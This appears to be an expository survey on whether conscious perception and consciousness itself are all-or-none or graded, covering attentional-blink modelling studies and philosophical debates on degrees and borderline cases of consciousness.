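| 8 | 0.03% | 8° |
| 4 | 2% | 11° |
| 2 | 14% | 15° |
| 1 | 37% | 18° |
| 0.5 | 61% | 19° |
| 0.25 | 78% | 19° |

Each step halves the signal, but the effect depends on the signal's initial strength. Going from 8 spikes to 4 mostly reduces precision. Going from 1 to 0.5 adds 24 percentage points of guessing but only about one degree of spread, which is so small that an experimenter would probably report no change in precision. The spread can never exceed 20° because even the least informative spike narrows the colour down that far.

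A defender of all-or-none access could reply that a trial with no spikes is an all-or-none failure. To address this, Taylor and Bays also ran a more realistic simulation, based on the response curves of 408 neurons recorded in the visual cortex of two macaques, with continuously varying activity and no separate guessing process. The mixture model still classified a large share of the answers as guesses when activity was low, and the fitted spread still levelled off near the typical width of the neurons' response curves.

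Data from people show a similar ceiling. In published experiments on memory for orientation, the fitted spread rose with the number of items people had to remember and levelled off at about 18° (orientations repeat every 180°). The median width of the macaque neurons' response curves was 23°. The two values match reasonably well for a comparison between species, although nobody has measured the response curves of the human neurons involved.

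The objection to the blink experiment is that the fitted spread was already near its ceiling at the longest interval between the targets, when the first should hardly interfere with the second. If so, a further loss of signal could only appear as more guessing, and constant precision is no evidence for all-or-none access. The weakest part of this objection is its estimate of the ceiling. Taylor and Bays lacked suitable recordings of colour neurons, so they averaged the largest spreads from four colour studies, including the blink experiment itself, and got about 22°. They have shown that a continuous loss of signal could explain the result, but they haven't independently established that the spread had no room to grow.

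The objection applies at least as well to the late cues, since Thibault and colleagues deliberately made their gratings hard to see. It could also explain Tang and colleagues' brain recordings. When people reported the second target accurately, the recordings carried a stronger but not sharper signal about its tilt, which is the kind of change Taylor and Bays assume. But Tang and colleagues averaged over many trials, so the weaker signal on inaccurate trials could also be a mixture of normal and absent signals.

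### One strength or two separate processes

Thibault and colleagues had already tested whether people were guessing at all, by comparing four models in which precision was either fixed or varied from trial to trial, with or without guesses. The model with fixed precision and guesses was best for 16 of the 17 people. This counts against two graded accounts, including one in which precision varies, as in a noisy population code. But they assumed a particular pattern of variation and did not test the population code itself. When activity is low, that code produces errors very like a mixture of guesses and equally precise answers, so the model with fixed precision and guesses could have come out best even if the population-code account is correct.

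Cohen, Keefe and Brady (2023), in *Perceptual Awareness Occurs Along a Graded Continuum*, later analysed the same data with a model that has a single strength and no guesses. In this model, every colour x on the wheel produces a signal

m(x) = d′f(x) + noise

and the person reports the colour with the largest signal. The function f(x) measures how similar colour x looks to the true one, and d′ is the strength of the representation relative to the noise. Similarity falls off quickly. A colour 5° from purple looks much more like purple than one 35° away does, but colours 120° and 150° away are equally unlike it. When d′ is low, noise often makes one of these distant colours win, and which one is a matter of chance. The errors then have the long flat tails that the mixture model attributes to guessing.

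Cohen and colleagues compared the two models with a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. The one-strength model scored better for 27 of the 28 people in the blink experiment, 15 of the 17 in the cueing experiment and 14 of the 15 in a new experiment with masked gratings. Adding a guessing rate to the one-strength model did not improve the score for anyone. The two models fitted about equally well overall, so much of this advantage came from the penalty. Across all the data, the mixture model had 876 parameters and the one-strength model had 474.

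Comparing conditions gives a better argument. If guessing and precision are separate, an experiment could produce many guesses with very precise answers, or very imprecise answers with no guesses. Cohen and colleagues plotted the fitted guessing rate against the fitted spread for 24 conditions with tilted gratings, from four kinds of experiment. All the points lay close to the curve that the one-strength model had predicted, and neither extreme combination appeared.

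This is strong evidence that one underlying quantity drives both the guessing rate and the spread, but that quantity could still operate a switch. In the simulations of ignition, for example, the strength of the input affects how likely the workspace is to ignite. Such a switch could also link the guessing rate to the spread, although its defenders would have to explain why the link follows the curve that similarity alone predicts.

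The fairest test would use targets clear enough to keep the spread well below its ceiling. An all-or-none blink should still produce only guesses, while a loss of signal should now reduce precision. Sy and colleagues (2021) found that precision fell during the blink when people had to judge the tilt of both targets. Cohen and colleagues reanalysed these data and found stronger representations than in the colour experiment, as the one-strength model requires. Sy and colleagues instead attributed the drop in precision to competition between the targets, because people had to judge the same feature in both. Karabay, Wilhelm and colleagues also used mixture models in *Two Faces of Perceptual Awareness During the Attentional Blink* and found that awareness during the blink can be gradual. Like Sy and colleagues, they concluded that the blink is sometimes graded and sometimes all-or-none. The population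 code predicts the same variety from a single process, which makes it the simpler explanation.

### Knowing that something appeared and knowing what it was

Someone who has to guess which way a grating is tilted may still have noticed the grating. Halder, Raya and Sridharan (2025), in *Distinct neural bases of subcomponents of the attentional blink*, separated failures to detect a grating from failures to identify its tilt. Their 24 participants watched a stream of plaid patterns in which the second target was a tilted grating on two-thirds of trials and missing on the rest. They answered "clockwise", "anticlockwise" or "absent", so someone who gave the wrong tilt had still detected the target.

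Detection of the grating was 8.9 percentage points less accurate soon after the first target than at long intervals, and discrimination of its tilt was 13.5 points less accurate. These losses overlap, because a person who misses the grating can't report its tilt. But people also reported the wrong tilt more often during the blink. A signal detection model showed that they had become less sensitive rather than more cautious. Failures of detection went with weaker waves over the back of the head, including the P3, while failures of discrimination went with weaker synchrony between frontal and parietal areas at 20–30 cycles per second.

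These results are evidence against a single switch that admits the whole target or nothing. They fit the partial awareness hypothesis, in which features enter consciousness separately, but they do not show whether either loss is graded. In *Perceptual Processing is Not Spared During the Attentional Blink*, Zivony, Shanny and Lamy (2018) found that the blink impaired reports of a target's identity and category more than reports of its colour, although people did about equally well on both outside the blink. Colour-wheel reports may therefore underestimate what people lose.

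The cueing result leaves a similar question about what the cue changes, because it drew attention to a place as well as a moment. Rodríguez-San Esteban, Capizzi and colleagues (2026), in *Retro-cue alerting effects on conscious perception across different levels of target visibility*, point out that every earlier study with a clear benefit from late cues involved some spatial information. They designed four experiments without it, with 35 people in each analysis. A faint grating appeared in the centre of the screen, and a tone with no location played up to 400 milliseconds before or after it, or not at all. If a late tone improves perception, a general boost in alertness is enough to rescue a fading trace. If only spatial cues work, people may have to select the trace by its location.

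The study therefore helps isolate what a late cue has to do. It is less suited to the dispute about guessing, because people chose between two tilts and then answered "seen" or "unseen". More correct answers could mean fewer complete misses or less blurred impressions, and Thibault and colleagues used continuous report because of this ambiguity. The study's introduction still cites their result as a discrete, all-or-none transition, but that interpretation now needs a defence against the one-strength model.

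### Whether errors measure experience

Thibault and colleagues assume that someone who cannot report a single grating less than a second after it appeared did not consciously see it. This is plausible for most trials, but a person's information about the tilt could differ from what she experienced. A person who experiences a patch without a definite tilt will guess, and the mixture model will classify the grating as missed. If she does not consciously see the grating but unconscious information steers her hand towards the right tilt, the model will classify it as seen.

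Cohen and colleagues accept the second possibility. They suggest that information might enter awareness all at once even though its content varies by degrees, and that people might use noisy information without being aware of it. Their success in modelling the errors would then show only that the information is graded, which is a weaker conclusion than the one in their paper's title.

Precision is also a poor measure of clarity, because a viewer might reproduce the tilt of a faint grating as exactly as that of a bold one. Visibility ratings measure clarity more directly. *The Experiential Blink* reports that these ratings and accuracy changed differently as the interval between the two targets varied.

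Researchers could collect both an error and a rating on every trial, with targets of several strengths, and compare the ratings on trials with errors of the same size. If the ratings formed two clusters while the errors followed a single strength, people would have graded information about the target but would describe their experience as all-or-none. The clusters could partly reflect how people used the rating scale, so the experiment would also need to vary the scale.

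## Whether being conscious can itself be a matter of degree

In the experiments on ratings and errors, the viewers were awake and definitely conscious, and only their experience of the stimulus was in doubt. With a patient waking from an anaesthetic, or a garden snail, the question is whether the patient or the snail is conscious at all, and to what degree. The philosopher Andrew Lee (2020), in *Does sentience come in degrees?*, separates three claims that people tend to confuse. First, one creature might be more conscious than another. Second, if so, the degrees of consciousness might form a continuum or a series of steps. Third, some creatures might be neither definitely conscious nor definitely not conscious.

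A property can come in degrees without having borderline cases, and the reverse:

| | Some things have more of it than others | Nothing has more of it than anything else |
|---|---|---|
| **Has borderline cases** | Being tall | Being a scientist |
| **Has no borderline cases** | Having mass | Being an even number |

### More conscious, or conscious of more?

Sceptics about degrees argue that either there is something it is like to be a creature or there is not. "More conscious" could then only mean more awake, or conscious of richer or clearer contents. Peter Carruthers, in *The Negative Semantic Argument*, gives the example of a patient on a hospital trolley as an anaesthetic takes effect. She is only partly awake and may hear just a mumble of voices, but there is definitely something it is like to be her. Carruthers concludes that it makes no sense to talk of degrees of phenomenal consciousness.

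The example suggests that the patient is not a borderline case, but it leaves open whether she is as conscious as her surgeon. An object either has mass or does not, yet a brick has more mass than a feather. Lee and Mankowitz (2026), in *The Gradability of ‘Conscious’*, argue that "conscious" sometimes works this way, as a minimal-standard adjective like "wet". A little water is enough to make a towel wet, but one towel can be wetter than another. Jonathan Simon, in *Vagueness and Zombies*, denies that there are borderline cases of consciousness but allows that consciousness may come in degrees of intensity.

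So the sceptic needs a further argument that no quantity deserves to be called an amount of consciousness. Tim Bayne, Jakob Hohwy and Adrian Owen gave one in 2016. They denied that individuals can be "ordered on the basis of how conscious they are" in the way they can be ordered by age or height. A dreamer may have vivid experiences but respond to nothing, while a drowsy person answers questions but takes in little. An overall ranking can depend on how such features are weighted. Suppose one animal scores 8 for the vividness of its experiences and 2 for their variety, while another scores 3 and 9. The second leads by 12 to 10 if the scores count equally, but the first leads by 18 to 15 if vividness counts double.

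Jonkisz, Wierzchoń and Binder (2017), in *Four-Dimensional Graded Consciousness*, accept that consciousness has several dimensions but hold that it can still come in degrees. Two creatures may each rank higher than the other on a different dimension, but a third that ranks above both on every dimension would be more conscious than either, however the dimensions are weighted. Having several dimensions therefore rules out a single scale on which every creature has a place, but still allows some comparisons. Their proposed dimensions are the quality of experience, the abstractness of its content, the complexity of the bodily mechanism and the usefulness of the information. Only the first is directly about how anything feels. A complex mechanism, for example, makes a creature more conscious only if some theory connects the two.

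In 2020, Lee advised against talking about degrees of consciousness until researchers better understood how experiences are structured. In *Degrees of Consciousness*, Lee (2023) instead argues that the most prominent objections to such degrees fail. He develops an account of what it takes for a quantity to count as degrees of consciousness, and concludes that whether consciousness comes in degrees depends on which theory is correct, but that most theories imply it does.

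The comparison with "wet" suggests that such a quantity should, at a minimum, be zero in every unconscious creature and above zero in every conscious one. Wakefulness fails this test because people have experiences while they dream. The intensity of pain fails too, because a conscious creature may feel none. The number of things a creature is experiencing passes, as does integrated information if the theory built on it is correct. The reach of a broadcast would fail if consciousness required, say, at least ten receiving modules, because a creature with five would have a positive score and no experience.

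A sceptic can reply that the number of things a creature experiences is a fact about the contents of its experience, not about how conscious it is. This disagreement is partly about words. In *The Light & the Room*, Lee points out that when we picture consciousness as an inner light, "consciousness" can mean either the light, which is whatever makes a creature feel some way at all, or the illuminated room, which is what it feels like to be that creature. Nobody disputes that some rooms contain more than others. The remaining question is whether the light itself can be brighter or dimmer, and we cannot answer it from the grammar of "conscious". Lee successfully defends the question against the charge that it is meaningless, but a positive answer has to come from a theory of consciousness.

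### The case for borderline consciousness

Consciousness could come in degrees and still have a sharp line between the least conscious creature and the unconscious ones. In *Borderline consciousness*, Schwitzgebel (2023) argues that there is no such line. This is different from saying that a definite experience can have vague contents, as when someone imagines a speckled hen without imagining a particular number of speckles.

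Schwitzgebel begins with four options: nothing is conscious, everything is conscious, a sharp line divides conscious systems from the rest, or there are borderline cases. He finds the first two highly counterintuitive and argues that they mostly postpone the choice between the last two. Someone who thinks every electron is conscious, for example, still has to say which combinations of particles are conscious, unless they think every collection is, however scattered.

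He argues against a sharp line by comparing consciousness with baldness. Whether a man is bald depends on how much hair he has, and no single hair makes the difference. According to most scientific theories, consciousness depends on something equally gradual, such as how widely a brain shares information or how flexibly an animal learns. These abilities vary in small steps between species, over evolution and as a fetus develops.

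A gradual cause can have a sudden effect, as when cooling water freezes, but freezing changes many properties of water at once. If consciousness began in the same way, memory, attention and behaviour should all change together when it appeared. Schwitzgebel finds no consistent sign of this in sleep, anaesthesia, early development or the animal kingdom. Waking up changes a great deal quickly, but it cannot be the point where consciousness begins, since people are already conscious when they dream. If consciousness could appear with almost none of these other changes, it would make hardly any difference to what a creature does.

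The change might also be small because the first consciousness is tiny. On what Schwitzgebel calls the luminous penny view, a person has a fortune in experience and some simple animal has a single penny, which is still definitely more than nothing. He asks which animal would have so little. A lizard has complex vision, so if it sees consciously at all, it presumably sees more than a grey dot. The same goes for ants and snails. A defender of this view therefore has to look to very simple systems and accept that they are conscious.

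This is a strong argument against a sharp line somewhere in the middle of the animal kingdom. It has less force against a theory on which any amount of some quantity is enough for consciousness, provided the theory's defenders accept how widespread consciousness would then be. Schwitzgebel accepts that sudden transitions may be typical, and denies only that every transition is sudden.

### The case for a sharp line

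His opponents reply that borderline consciousness is inconceivable, because even dim consciousness is still consciousness, just as a dim light is still on. According to Schwitzgebel, Michael Antony argues that anyone who grasps a vague concept can picture a series running from clear non-cases to clear cases. For baldness, the series could be men with less and less hair. Antony thinks that nothing can vary in this way for consciousness. He rules out a point of view because anything that has one is already conscious, and he rules out brain structure because our concept of consciousness leaves open whether consciousness is physical.

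Simon holds that every borderline case has a description that lets a competent speaker see why it is borderline. For "tall", in a room of European men of ordinary size, "5 feet 10 inches" is such a description. Simon argues that no physical description could do this for consciousness, because people can conceive of zombies, beings physically just like us but with no experience. For example, a message in a creature's brain might be on the cusp of reaching enough systems to count as globally broadcast. A speaker who knew all the physical facts about the case could still suppose that the creature was definitely a zombie, so the description does not show her a borderline case. Descriptions of falling asleep or of a fading sound also fail, because they are compatible with an exact cutoff that nobody notices.

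Schwitzgebel answers that nobody can meet the demand to imagine a borderline state of consciousness. Anyone who tries to imagine what such a state is like imagines a definite experience, but a borderline state is not definitely like anything. Similarly, someone looking through a filter that showed only definitely bald people would see no borderline cases of baldness. If Schwitzgebel is right, people would fail to imagine borderline conscious states even if they existed, so the failure is poor evidence against them. His argument is not evidence for them either, and those who believe in them have to accept that nobody can imagine or remember one from the inside and that our grasp of the concept of consciousness is incomplete.

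Simon's side faces a different problem, because the leading theories define consciousness in vague terms, such as "widely available". If consciousness is not vague, then, as Simon says, none of these theories can be more than approximately correct. A materialist can also reject the argument by denying its premise that every borderline case comes with a description that reveals it. Schwitzgebel points out that people in the year 1500 had a concept of life that referred to something real, even though they had a poor idea of what would count as a borderline case.

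Michael Tye sees force in both arguments. He thinks that consciousness must be vague if it depends on brain states, but that nobody can conceive of a borderline case. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, his 2021 book *Vagueness and the Evolution of Consciousness* proposes a basic ingredient called consciousness*, which all matter has and which is not vague. A person is conscious because her particles pass this ingredient on to brain states that are "poised" to guide action and thought, whereas a rock has no such states. The reviewer objects that being poised is itself a matter of degree, so it would be arbitrary which of two nearly identical brain states received the ingredient. Schwitzgebel reads Tye as conceding that it can be indeterminate whether an animal is conscious, in which case Tye's proposal adds a new property to all matter without eliminating borderline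 cases.

### How many modules make a broadcast global?

Workspace theorists have to decide how many modules a broadcast must reach for a system to be conscious. LIDA's broadcast reaches nearly every module, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini require a broadcast to reach enough of them, but neither account gives a minimum number.

Suppose a human brain has 20 modules that can receive a broadcast, including those for speech, planning and memory, and imagine a series of designs, each with one receiver fewer than the last, down to a design with only one. Every design has ignition, so a content reaches either all of the receivers or none. Recordings from any of these brains would show the same abrupt switch between trials, so we could not use them to find where in the series the broadcast stopped being global. Modules come in whole numbers, but that does not give "global" a sharp boundary, just as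 being able to count hairs does not give "bald" one.

Real minds differ in less orderly ways. Carruthers notes that the systems that receive broadcasts in other animals resemble the human ones in some respects but not others. A module might receive every broadcast but be able to do little with it. In *Disunity and Indeterminacy in Artificial Consciousness*, Schwitzgebel adds that an engineer could build a system in which one content reaches half of the modules and another reaches a different half.

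Ignition can also fade out from one design to the next. In the one-variable model of ignition, activity has two stable levels only if the feedback, bw, is more than 4. With the input set so that the two levels lie equally far from 0.5, they are:

| Feedback (bw) | Lower level | Upper level |
|---|---|---|
| 4 or less | 0.50 (the only level) | 0.50 (the only level) |
| 4.04 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| 4.4 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
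| 5 | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| 8 | 0.02 | 0.98 |

The boundary at 4 is mathematically exact, but designs just above and just below it behave almost identically. If it separated conscious from unconscious designs, consciousness would begin where hardly anything else changed. A theorist could instead draw the line where the two levels are far enough apart, but would then have to specify how far is enough. Schwitzgebel suggests that an artificial system could have "half-ignitions" that are neither definitely conscious nor definitely not.

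Even in a brain with strong feedback, ignition takes time because activity has to pass through the levels between low and high. Someone who holds that borderline consciousness is impossible, even for a millisecond, therefore has to say that consciousness begins more abruptly than the process that produces it.

A workspace theorist could choose how many modules are required, but Carruthers objects that this would be a stipulation, not a discovery. The theorist could instead drop the word "global" and count any self-sustaining loop as conscious, including a circuit with a single receiver. A theorist who wants neither option can accept borderline cases of consciousness.

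Carruthers himself thinks that broadcasting is all-or-nothing in adult humans, and that each person forms the concept of phenomenal consciousness from her own case. That concept does not settle how closely another mind must resemble hers to count as conscious, so he concludes that there is no fact of the matter about whether animals are phenomenally conscious. This makes animals borderline cases in the sense used here, although Carruthers insists that phenomenal consciousness has no degrees. He adds that this does not matter, because someone who knew everything about how an animal's mind works would have nothing left to find out.

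Readers of his post found this hard to accept. One pointed out that most of us still regard people as conscious when brain damage has left them unable to understand language or introspect. Carruthers replied that such intuitions carry no weight, and he extended his conclusion to infants, young children and some adults with brain damage. So a workspace theorist can hold that a word either reaches consciousness in an adult or does not, and also that there is no fact about whether an infant is conscious at all.
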